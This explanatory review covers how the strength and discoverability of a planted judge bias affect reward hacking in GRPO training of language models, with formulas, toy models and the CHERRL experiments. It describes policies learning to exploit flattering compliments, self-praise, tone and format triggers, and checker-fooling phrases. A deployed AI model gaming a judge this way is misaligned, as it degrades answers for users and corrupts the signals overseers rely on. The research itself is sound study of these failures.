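# How the Strength and Discoverability of a Planted Judge Bias Affect Reward Hacking

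## What a planted judge bias is and which of its properties can be varied

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system gets a higher score in training without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a numerical reward strengthens whatever scored well. It now matters for large language models because developers use reinforcement learning to improve answers that no simple rule can mark, such as essays or medical advice. Often a second language model scores these answers against a list of criteria. Such models tend to give too much credit for certain features regardless of the answer's quality, such as length, flattery, or a confident claim that the answer meets every requirement. To study how these errors turn into behaviour, researchers add a planted bias, a flaw whose workings they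 know exactly, to the scoring model and observe its effect on training.

### From a score to a change in the model

The model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, a judge scores every response, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The judge may be a language model that returns a graded score, or a program that compares a final answer with a key or runs submitted code against tests. A judge that can only accept or reject is called a checker. The judge's output is the proxy reward, which stands in for the quality the developer cares about and is the only information about that quality the algorithm receives.

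Most experiments on planted biases use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close variant of it. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of G responses, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives response i an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

m is the mean of the group's G rewards and s is their standard deviation. A response that scores above its group's mean gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while one that scores below it becomes less likely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) sampled 8.

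For example, an invented judge scores answers to everyday questions from 0 to 1. Its one flaw is that it adds a fixed bonus whenever an answer ends by complimenting the user on a thoughtful question. The compliment is the trigger, the feature that the judge wrongly rewards. In one group of four answers, only D, the worst, ends with a compliment.

| Answer | Score, no bonus | Advantage | Score, bonus 0.1 | Advantage | Score, bonus 0.5 | Advantage |
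| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | +1.41 | 0.8 | +1.61 | 0.8 | +0.58 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.23 | 0.6 | −0.96 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.23 | 0.6 | −0.96 |
| D (compliment) | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.5 | −1.15 | 0.9 | +1.35 |

Without the bonus, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so D's normalized score is (0.4 − 0.6) / 0.141 = −1.41. A bonus of 0.5 raises the mean to 0.725 and D's normalized score to (0.9 − 0.725) / 0.130 = +1.35, so training strengthens the worst answer most. A bonus of 0.1 leaves D below the mean, so training still discourages it, but slightly less. If answer B had ended with the compliment instead, a bonus of 0.1 would have raised B above the mean. The effect of a given bonus therefore depends on the quality of the answers that carry the trigger.

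In the version of GRPO with one reward per response, every token of a response receives the same advantage. The update therefore makes both D's compliment and the poor answer before it more likely. It takes many groups, with compliments on both good and bad answers, for the compliment to emerge as what the high-scoring responses share.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate depends on the group size and on how one computes the standard deviation. For example, dividing by G − 1 instead of G changes A's first advantage from 1.41 to 1.22. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, lists GRPO variants that make larger changes. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which all responses have the same reward, since such groups carry no information about what to prefer. A bonus of 0.5 therefore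 has no fixed effect, and under standard GRPO its effect depends on how widely the scores in a group already differ.

### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Almost every judge is hackable in this sense, but the result doesn't establish whether a particular training run will lead to reward hacking.

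"Poor" also has to be judged against some standard, and researchers have chosen different ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it reward hacking when the trained policy's true reward is lower than that of the base policy it started from. In its traffic example, cars that learn to maximise average speed block the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely while everyone else stands still. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) instead classifies single responses, counting a response as a hack if it earns the reward only when the loophole is present.

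These yardsticks can give different results for the same run. Suppose the policy learns to end every answer with a compliment while the quality of the answers themselves rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and that training without the bonus would have raised it to 0.8. The final policy is better than the starting one, so no hacking occurred by the *Correlated Proxies* definition, but the bias prevented two thirds of the possible gain. The narrower term "exploitation" here means that the policy produces the trigger more often because the judge rewards it. Harm to the answers is measured separately.

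### Why experimenters plant a bias

Neither measurement is easy with a real judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, name three obstacles. First, true quality is usually unobservable, so a rise in the judge's score from 0.6 to 0.8 may reflect better answers or more effective flattery. Second, a judge has several biases at once, and if compliments, length and bullet points all increase together, nobody can tell which of them the judge was rewarding. Third, no one knows when the hacking began, so there is nothing to test an explanation or a detection method against.

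They write the judge's score for a response y to a prompt x as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here r_true is the quality the developer wants, B is the joint effect of all the judge's biases, and ε is noise. They say that reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises over training while the average of r_true stalls or falls. A policy can learn to increase B, for example by writing compliments if the judge favors them, but it can't learn to increase ε. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, given whether the response is correct, it is independent of the prompt and the response, and systematic if it depends on them.

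CHERRL, the test environment of Wang and colleagues, adds one more term, under the experimenter's control:

$$J_{\text{proxy}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \cdot b$$

J_clean is the score of an ordinary judge model, b is 1 if a second judge detects the trigger and 0 if it does not, and α is the bonus size. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that J_clean still contains r_true, noise and every natural flaw of the ordinary judge, but the proxy reward differs from J_clean by exactly α · b. The experimenter can therefore measure at any step how much of the proxy reward comes from the planted bias.

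The clean reward is an imperfect measure of quality. Two of the paper's authors rescored a sample of responses from 24 training steps by hand, and the clean reward differed from their scores by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to track large changes, but a planted bonus of 0.1 would be about as large as the clean judge's ordinary error on a single response, which makes weak biases hard to study this way.

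Egashira and colleagues avoid that difficulty by choosing a task with a computable answer (summing long decimal numbers) and planting errors in an otherwise exact checker. Their clean reward is therefore actual correctness, but the task is far from the open-ended writing for which developers need model judges.

### Four quantities behind the word "strength"

A planted bias can be strong, or salient, in at least four ways, and an experiment that varies one of them may provide little evidence about the others.

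The bonus size, α, is how much the compliment adds to the score, measured on the same scale as the clean reward. It can be varied only when the judge gives graded scores. For example, a graded judge might add 0.5 for a compliment, whether the answer is good or bad. When a pass/fail checker wrongly accepts a response, it changes a 0 to a 1, so the error is always as large as the whole scale, and a response that was already correct gains nothing from the trigger.

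The acceptance rate measures how reliably the trigger works. It is the share of wrong responses containing the trigger that the judge rewards. The invented judge might recognise only six in ten compliments because the others are too subtle. The acceptance rate differs from the checker's overall false-positive rate, which Gupta and Joshi define as the probability of a reward given that the response is incorrect. Suppose two checkers each accept 2% of wrong answers when training starts. One errs at random, and the other accepts exactly the wrong answers that contain a compliment. The first checker's false-positive rate stays at 2% during training, but the second's can climb towards 100% as the policy adds compliments to more of its wrong answers.

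Coverage is the share of prompts on which the flaw applies. For example, the judge might add its bonus only when the question is about health. A bonus given to one compliment in five on every prompt has the same average as a bonus given to every compliment on a fifth of the prompts, but in the second case a policy could learn to recognise those prompts and give compliments only there. Published measurements do not always separate coverage from how often the bonus arrives on a given prompt. Lyu and colleagues measure acceptance as the share of 471 mathematics problems on which a judge accepts a given string, so a value of 60% could describe a judge that accepts the string 60% of the time on every problem, or one that always accepts it on 60% of the problems and never on the rest.

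All of these are properties of the judge, whereas the starting rate is a property of the policy. It is the share of responses that already contain the trigger before reinforcement learning begins. The starting rate matters because GRPO can only strengthen what the policy samples. If one answer in 100,000 ends with a compliment and a run consists of 300 steps with 256 responses each, the expected number of compliments in the entire run is less than one, so a bonus of 5 would do as little as a bonus of 0.5. With a starting rate of 0.5% and an acceptance rate of 80%, the same run begins with about one rewarded compliment per step. The product of the starting rate and the acceptance rate is called the exposure, and Lyu and colleagues use it to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first.

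### Discoverability as a result and as a cause

Discoverability, or how easily a policy finds a bias, can be either a result that researchers measure or a variable that they set. Wang and colleagues use the term for how quickly the policy finds the bias, which they measure by the onset, the training step at which exploitation passes a threshold. An experimenter can also set how easy a bias is to find without changing the judge. Lyu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the policy beforehand on data in which a chosen share of the responses contained the trigger, which changes how often the policy produces the trigger before it trains against the judge.

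An explanation can become circular when it shifts from one sense to the other. For example, it is circular to say that the policy exploited the compliment late because the compliment was hard to discover, if the late onset is the only evidence of that difficulty. Lyu and colleagues remark that CHERRL characterises each bias from its own training run. Wang and colleagues do offer a separate measurement to explain the onset, which is how strongly the trigger went together with good answers in the first 60 steps, so their explanation is not circular. But the measurement does not provide a forecast, because it can only be taken after training has started with the bonus already in force.

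### Whether, when and how far

Changing the strength of the bias can affect whether the policy exploits it, when the exploitation starts, and how far it goes.

A run can only show whether exploitation starts before the run ends. Lyu and colleagues stop after 300 steps. They count a flaw as exploited when the share of outputs that carry the trigger, are wrong and are accepted has risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations. If a run never meets this criterion, it is unclear whether exploitation would have started after step 300 or not at all.

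The recorded onset of reward hacking depends on the criterion used to define it, and some criteria are themselves affected by the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues date the onset by two signals together, the average gap between proxy and clean reward and the share of top-scoring responses that show the trigger. The gap equals the bonus size times the share of responses to which the judge awarded the bonus. A gap of 0.10 therefore means that 20% of responses received the bonus if the bonus is 0.5, but 10% if it is 1.0. An experimenter who doubles the bonus without changing the gap threshold could record an earlier onset even if compliments spread at the same pace. A criterion that counts responses, like that of Lyu and colleagues, does not have this problem.

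The extent of the hacking can be measured by the final share of responses with the trigger and by the damage to the clean reward. Egashira and colleagues assess the damage by comparing each run with training on an error-free checker. The clean reward may lag behind but end at a similar level (delay), rise but settle lower (plateau), or fall during training (collapse). The trigger share and the damage need not move together. Once every answer ends with a compliment, a judge that adds 0.5 for it gives the whole group the same bonus, which cancels out of the advantage, so differences in real quality determine the update again. A checker that accepts every answer with a compliment instead gives the whole group a reward of 1, so all advantages are zero and learning stops, regardless of the answers' quality.

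Experimenters mostly plant large, simple biases, such as a bonus worth half the quality scale or a keyword that always works. Real judges may have several interacting flaws that depend on the prompt as well as the response, as Egashira and colleagues point out about checkers. It is unknown whether a curve relating bias strength to exploitation for strong biases also holds for weak ones. Weak, spread-out flaws may take effect so late, or in such different ways, that the curve can't reliably predict their effects.

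## What theory predicts about the size and frequency of a bias

Simple models of the training update predict that the size of a bonus changes how strongly each sampled trigger moves the policy, while the trigger's starting rate changes how often there is a trigger to learn from. The four models below use invented numbers, not experimental results, and leave out most of what happens inside a language model. They are useful because they imply differently shaped dose-response curves, which experiments can confirm or rule out.

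### Bonus size under group normalization

Suppose the policy ends a share p of its answers with a compliment, and good and bad answers are equally likely to carry one. The clean scores have a standard deviation of s, and the judge adds a bonus of α for the compliment. Answers with a compliment then score α higher on average than answers without one. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, to which the bonus itself contributes. A bonus that goes to a share p of the answers has a variance of α²p(1 − p), which adds to the clean variance s² because compliments and quality are independent. The average difference in advantage between answers with and without the compliment is therefore

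$$\text{gap} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s^2 + \alpha^2 p(1-p)}}$$

With s = 0.2, this gives:

| Share of answers with the compliment | Gap at bonus 0.3 | Gap at bonus 1.0 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.47 | 4.10 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.86 | 1.55 |

The size of the bonus matters most while the compliment is rare. The bonus then hardly affects the spread, so a bonus 3.3 times as large makes the gap 2.8 times as large. Once half of the answers contain the compliment, a larger bonus also increases the spread, which offsets much of its effect on the gap. At that frequency, the gap cannot exceed 2, however large the bonus is.

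*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for rewards that sum several components. If the components are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between one component and the advantage equals that component's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For the bonus of 1.0, this correlation is 0.57 when 2% of answers contain the compliment and 0.93 when half of them do. A rare trigger is therefore strongly reinforced each time it appears but accounts for less of the whole update. Ichihara and colleagues also trained a model to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The readability score varied more, and under GRPO it rose from 0.70 to 0.86 while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

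The formula for the gap needs a correction for small groups. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that no advantage can exceed √(n − 1) in a group of n responses. For a group of eight, that limit is 2.65 and the gap cannot exceed 3.02, so a gap of 4.10 is impossible. One response with a compliment is already an eighth of such a group, and putting p = 1/8 into the formula gives gaps of 1.34 and 2.59. The larger bonus is therefore 1.9 times as effective instead of 2.8 times. The original figures hold approximately in a group of 64.

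The size of a bonus doesn't matter when the clean scores in a group are identical. If all eight answers to a hard question have the same clean score and only one earns the bonus by ending with a compliment, that answer's advantage is 2.65 whether the bonus is 0.01 or 1. Noise in a judge's graded scores usually prevents such ties, but they are common with a checker, which gives every failed attempt a 0. Li and colleagues use this to explain why a small weight on an easy side reward offers little protection on hard prompts. They rewarded models for correct mathematics answers and, separately, for answers that were negative numbers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, almost all answers ended up negative at every weight they tried for the side reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, though this took longer at smaller weights. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a weight of 0.1, negative answers did not take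 over during the run, but they might have done so in a longer one.

### How long a rare trigger takes to spread

To estimate timing, reduce the policy to a choice between two options, ending with a compliment or not. A softmax policy turns adjustable numbers into probabilities, and with two options a single number is enough, the log-odds ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the compliment earns a net gain of Δ, the average reward rises with ℓ at a rate of Δp(1 − p). A plain gradient step with learning rate η therefore adds ηΔp(1 − p) to ℓ. To get the change in p, multiply by p(1 − p) again:

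$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

One factor of p arises because the policy has to write compliments before they can earn anything. The other arises because a given shift in log-odds changes a small probability very little. While p is small, the solution is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p(t)} = \eta\,\Delta\,t$$

where p₀ is the starting rate. The compliment thus takes over after about 1/(ηΔp₀) steps. With ηΔ = 0.5, the full equation gives 114 steps for a trigger that starts at 2% to reach half of all answers. A trigger that starts at 1% needs 216 steps, and one that starts at 0.5% needs 419. Nearly half of the 114 steps pass before the share has even doubled to 4%, so a long quiet period followed by a sudden rise doesn't require any change in the judge or the policy's abilities. Doubling the net gain halves all of these times, which makes it almost interchangeable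 with doubling the starting rate.

This equation describes an average, but a real run depends on which responses the policy samples. If 2% of responses contain a compliment, a group of eight has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of including at least one, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. In a group with no compliments, the bonus has no effect, however large it is. If the starting rate is 0.1% and each step samples 32 groups of eight, a compliment appears only about once every four steps, so chance has a large effect on when the rise begins.

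GRPO's normalization changes the speed of learning but not the inverse relation, at least for accept-or-reject rewards. Li and colleagues show that for such rewards, the average GRPO update is the plain gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on the acceptance rate. For groups of eight, their formula gives a factor between about 1.9 and 2.6.

The starting rate would matter much less if each step moved the log-odds by a fixed amount, however rare the trigger was. The time to takeover would then depend on the logarithm of the starting rate, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% would lengthen the wait by half, whereas in the gradient model it lengthens the wait about ninefold. Lyu and colleagues found that, across 14 onsets, the onset step had a rank correlation of −0.84 with exposure and 0.73 with a logarithmic growth time. These correlations slightly favour the inverse relation, but 14 onsets are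 too few to be conclusive.

With more than two options, the trigger may have to compete with another option that is also improving. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a three-option example in which the policy came close to the optimum within 100 iterations when the best option started at 5% and a worse competitor at 1%. When the two starting rates were swapped, the policy first moved towards the competitor and needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. Li and colleagues find the same kind of detour when a shortcut always earns a reward and an honest attempt succeeds about nine times in ten. Starting from 5% shortcuts and 45% honest attempts, the honest attempts spread first, then the shortcut took over and reached 99% after about 10,000 iterations. A fall in the trigger's share early in training is therefore weak evidence that the policy won't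 exploit a flaw later.

These models imply that training without a drift penalty eventually exploits any flaw with a lasting net gain, however small. The strength of the bias affects only when this happens. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that training also converges to the option with the highest reward when the updates come from random samples, although a bad start can still cause long plateaus. Convergence can be very slow. In one of Li and colleagues' calculations, a shortcut that started at 1% and had only a small edge over honest attempts needed a million iterations to reach 99%.

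The guarantee is also weaker for language models. According to *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), convergence holds for any constant learning rate when each option has its own parameter, but the proof needs extra conditions on the features when options share them. A language model's possible responses share nearly all its parameters, and nobody has shown that language models meet such conditions.

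### The effect of a penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the average reward minus this penalty:

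$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of response y, and R(y) is the reward for y. If compliments are independent of clean quality, the quality terms cancel when we compare answers with and without a compliment, so the final odds of a compliment are the starting odds times exp(α/β).

The table applies this to a starting rate of 1% and β = 0.1. In the last column, the penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction.

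| Bonus | Odds multiplied by | Final share, usual penalty | Final share, reversed penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.046 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.23 | 10 | 9% | 57% |
| 0.46 | 99 | 50% | 79% |
| 0.92 | 9,900 | 99% | 89% |

Under the usual penalty, the final share of answers containing the trigger follows an S-shaped curve as the bonus grows. Doubling a small bonus from 0.023 to 0.046 changes almost nothing, while doubling it from 0.23 to 0.46 takes the trigger from occasional use to half of all answers. The share reaches 50% when the bonus equals β times the logarithm of the starting odds against the trigger. The starting rate therefore has only a modest effect on where a penalised run ends up. If the compliment started at 0.01% instead of 1%, the 50% point would move only from 0.46 to 0.92. The starting rate has a strong effect on timing, however. In the model without a penalty, the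 same change would make the takeover about a hundred times slower.

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the penalty pulls the log-odds back towards their starting value during training, at a rate equal to β times the distance they have moved. If the reward pushes steadily, the log-odds therefore settle where the push and pull balance, at a distance from the starting value equal to the push divided by β.

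In practice, GRPO changes the curve because it normalizes the rewards but not the penalty, so the penalty has to balance the gap from the first model instead of the raw bonus. When the spread of the clean scores is s = 0.2, the bonus needed for a 50% share falls from 0.46 to about 0.09. An experiment that reports only α and β therefore omits this spread, which is needed to predict the result.

The effect of a bonus also depends on the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty averages over responses from the trained policy, and the reversed penalty over responses from the starting model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under the reversed penalty, the share of responses left for all other behaviour is at most about β divided by the reward difference. This share shrinks slowly as the bonus grows, whereas under the usual penalty it shrinks exponentially.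 Under the reversed penalty, a rare trigger's share rises steeply once the bonus exceeds β and then levels off gradually, as the last column of the table shows.

The calculation also assumes that the judge's error has a fixed size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not negligible. A planted bonus of 0.5 is not heavy-tailed, but a learned reward model's errors might be.

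As β approaches zero, the S-curve turns into a step at zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that with a small enough β, any reward advantage outweighs closeness to the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that maximising average reward creates the pressure to concentrate on one outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Whether a weak bias stays harmless may therefore depend on β, a training setting unrelated to the judge. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, trained without a KL penalty.

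### When an accept-or-reject judge strengthens a trigger

With a checker, the trigger competes against the acceptance of everything else the policy writes. Li and colleagues give the average change in a behaviour's softmax parameter, or logit, in one GRPO step:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_j] = \eta\,\kappa\,\pi_j\,(\mu_j - \bar{\mu})$$

Here πⱼ is the behaviour's current share of responses, μⱼ is the rate at which the judge accepts it, μ̄ is the average acceptance rate of all responses to the prompt, and κ is the positive factor from the normalization. Training therefore reinforces a trigger only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group.

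Suppose a checker accepts 60% of wrong answers that contain a compliment. On hard questions, where it accepts 20% of all responses, such an answer does better than average, so training reinforces it. On easy questions, where the checker accepts 65% of all responses, the same answer does slightly worse than average, so training discourages it. If honest answers to the hard questions improve until the checker accepts 70% of all responses, the compliment loses its advantage there too. The policy must therefore find an unreliable trigger early for training to reinforce it. A trigger that always works keeps its advantage until the checker accepts every response.

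Lyu and colleagues used this condition to predict which triggers a policy will exploit. Their expected-advantage score multiplies the starting rate by the difference between the trigger's acceptance rate and the average acceptance q₀, then divides by the standard deviation √(q₀(1 − q₀)). On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this score separated exploited from unexploited triggers with an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure alone. In one run, exposure alone predicted that the policy would exploit a fake system message, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. The judge accepted 26% of all responses, so the message had almost no advantage, and the policy did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi similarly report a planted trigger that worked half the time and that the policy never exploited.

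If the checker also accepts every honest attempt, the trigger has no net gain. Li and colleagues prove that the behaviour more common at the start then wins, and that an exact tie persists on average. The starting rate therefore determines whether exploitation happens at all, an exception to the rule that dose only sets the timing.

When the trigger harms the answer, a graded judge creates a threshold that the bonus must exceed before training favors the trigger. Suppose compliments displace useful information and lower the clean score by 0.1 on average. A bonus of α then gives a net gain of α − 0.1. With a bonus of 0.08, the net gain is negative, so training discourages compliments no matter how common they are or how long the run lasts. A bonus of 0.12 leaves a gain of 0.02, which the policy will eventually exploit, but about twenty times more slowly than the gain of 0.4 from a bonus of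 0.5. Under the usual KL penalty with coefficient β, the final odds of a compliment change by a factor of exp((α − 0.1)/β) if compliments lower every answer's clean score by the same amount.

The threshold depends on how much reward the policy loses by adding the compliment, and that loss can change. The policy might learn a shorter compliment that displaces nothing, and then a bonus of 0.08 would raise its total reward. The loss may also vary by prompt, for example 0.15 on medical questions and 0.02 on small talk. A policy that can tell the two apart would then exploit the bonus of 0.08 only in small talk. Averaged over all prompts, exploitation would rise gradually with the bonus, even though each kind of prompt has a sharp threshold.

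The model still treats the trigger as something the policy can adjust without changing anything else. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, drop that assumption and ask when wrong responses, or hacks, make up a growing share of those that a fixed checker accepts. They find that the share grows exactly when the sum of two terms, hack bias and leakage, is positive. Hack bias is never negative and is proportional to the current hacked share. Leakage depends on what the responses have in common inside the language model. It can be negative, but it is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For a rare trigger, hack bias is close to zero, so whether the share grows depends on leakage.

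This could explain a result that contradicts the simpler model, which predicts that a phrase with a 100% acceptance rate always spreads. Egashira and colleagues planted phrases that made their checker accept any answer. Rare phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer during training, while frequent phrases of the same kind caused performance to collapse. Learning correct arithmetic may have suppressed the style of answer that contained the rare phrases before the false rewards could strengthen it.

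### Telling the possible curves apart

The models imply three basic shapes for the dose-response curve, depending on the training setup and on what the trigger costs.

| Shape | Conditions | What an experiment should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse | No drift penalty, lasting net gain | Halving the starting rate or the net gain roughly doubles the onset step |
| S-shaped | Usual KL penalty, training long enough to settle | The log-odds of the final trigger share rise in a straight line with the bonus |
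| Threshold | The trigger lowers clean quality, or its acceptance is below average | No exploitation below a certain value, however long the run |

GRPO's normalization divides the bonus by the spread of rewards, which the bonus itself widens. Increasing an already large bonus therefore shortens the wait less than the inverse relation predicts, and the log-odds follow a curve rather than a straight line.

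An inverse curve can easily be mistaken for a threshold when runs are short. In the example with ηΔ = 0.5, triggers that start at 2% and 1% take over within 300 steps, while one that starts at 0.5% needs 419. An experimenter who stops at step 300 would see exploitation at the two higher rates and a flat line at the lowest. Extending the runs would settle the question, because only a limit caused by slow growth would move as the runs got longer.

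Plotting the reciprocal of the onset step against the bonus helps show the effect of bonus size. If exploiting the bias does not lower clean quality, the points should lie near a straight line through zero, bending at large bonuses because of the normalization. If it does, the line should reach zero where the bonus equals the loss in quality. Changing β distinguishes this threshold from an S-curve, because it moves the midpoint of the S-curve but not the threshold.

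Testing two bonus sizes can't distinguish these shapes, because all three can pass through any two rising points. An experiment would need at least four or five sizes, some of them small, and would have to vary the starting rate separately. It would also have to record the spread of the clean scores and measure onset by counting trigger responses. The small bonuses need the longest runs and the most repetitions. Near a threshold, a 0.01 difference in the bonus can double the time to onset, and chance differences between runs can easily hide that effect.

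## Experiments that add a bonus of known size to the reward

The CHERRL experiments cover too few bonus sizes to determine the shape of the dose-response curve. Wang and colleagues tried three sizes, all large, on only two biases. Their other runs kept the bonus at 0.5 and varied the kind of bias and the task. The experiments therefore show more about how the effect of the same bonus differs across biases and tasks than about the effect of increasing it.

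### The CHERRL training runs

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. Two copies of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, acted as judges. The clean judge scored each response against a rubric (the list of criteria for that prompt), and the biased judge only checked whether the response contained the trigger. With a bonus of 0.5, a response that the clean judge scores 0.6 gets a reward of 1.1 if it contains the trigger, which is more than a flawless response gets without it.

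The prompts came from VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with explicit constraints, and HealthBench, a dataset of invented medical conversations that experts wrote and reviewed. On each dataset, the team planted four biases, one per run. The lexical bias rewarded particular words, and the tone bias rewarded warm or reassuring phrases. The self-praise bias rewarded statements that the answer met the user's needs. The format bias rewarded a fixed structure, which on VerInstruct meant an answer in three parts.

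The lexical trigger was "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, but a closing phrase like "feel free to ask" on HealthBench. Comparing the lexical bias across the two datasets therefore means changing both the trigger and the task. The HealthBench trigger is also hard to distinguish from the warm endings that the tone bias rewarded.

### Dating the onset

The onset depends on the reward gap and on the trigger's share among high-scoring responses (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99). Wang and colleagues measure this share by searching for fixed text patterns instead of relying on the biased judge. They exclude steps with fewer than 20 high-scoring responses and average the gap and the share over five neighbouring steps.

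Since no threshold is obviously right, they combine three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the trigger share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 pairs, they find the first step at which both signals are high enough. They take the most common of these steps as the onset, choosing the earlier step in a tie, and use the earliest and latest steps as the range.

With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16% to 24% of all responses receive the bonus. A trigger that starts in 1% of responses must therefore become at least 16 times as common before the gap counts as the onset. The onset comes after this long period of growth, well after the policy first encounters the bias.

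To check the trigger labels, five authors independently labelled 120 responses from four runs by hand, without knowing which stage of training each came from. All five agreed on 85 responses, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring points on a three-point scale. This is good evidence that people can recognise the triggers, but it does not test the choice of thresholds.

Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model with analysis tools and access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and proxy rewards, but not the clean rewards. For the six runs in which exploitation occurred, the agent estimated that it began at steps 75, 86, 132, 383, 454 and 482. The threshold method gave 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478, respectively. Both methods put the runs in the same order, so the ranking of the biases seems fairly robust. The largest disagreement, 82 steps, was over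 the format bias, whose trigger spread gradually and had no clear starting point by any method.

### Equal bonuses with very different onsets

The eight runs at a bonus of 0.5 gave these results:

| Dataset | Bias | Onset step | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
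| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | – |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |

The latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest, and in two runs the policy never exploited the bias. The policy exploited the tone bias sooner than any other on HealthBench but never on VerInstruct, although the bias was worth half the quality scale on both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced the trigger in the two runs without exploitation. A reassuring closing is natural after a medical question but odd after a request to write something under constraints. They expect much longer training would have led to exploitation but did not test this. If the trigger was indeed rare, a bonus of 1.0 might not have helped much either,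 because a bonus can't reinforce a phrase the policy doesn't write.

The timing of exploitation was also a poor guide to its harm. The team tested the trained models on HealthBench or on an instruction-following benchmark, depending on the training data:

| Training reward | HealthBench score | Instruction-following score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean reward only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
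| With lexical bias | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| With tone bias | 43.2 | – |
| With format bias | – | 27.3 |
| With self-praise bias | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Self-praise was the last bias the policy learned to exploit on both datasets, but it did the most damage. After HealthBench training, the self-praising model scored 11 points below the model trained with a clean reward and nearly 7 below the model before any training. The policy exploited the tone bias about 400 steps earlier and ended slightly above its starting score, but it improved only about a tenth as much as the model trained with a clean reward.

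Some of the damage did not show up on general benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the policy trained with the self-praise bias from VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the policy trained with a clean reward scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model comparing the answers favors some of the same patterns that their biased judge rewarded. An evaluation can therefore fail to detect reward hacking if it shares the bias of the training reward.

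### Whether the trigger accompanies good answers

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in onset to what they call entanglement, the tendency of a trigger to appear in good answers. They measure it with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, counting an answer as successful if its clean reward exceeds 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that the trigger is more common in successful answers. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.111 and 0.205, and the odds ratio is about 0.54.

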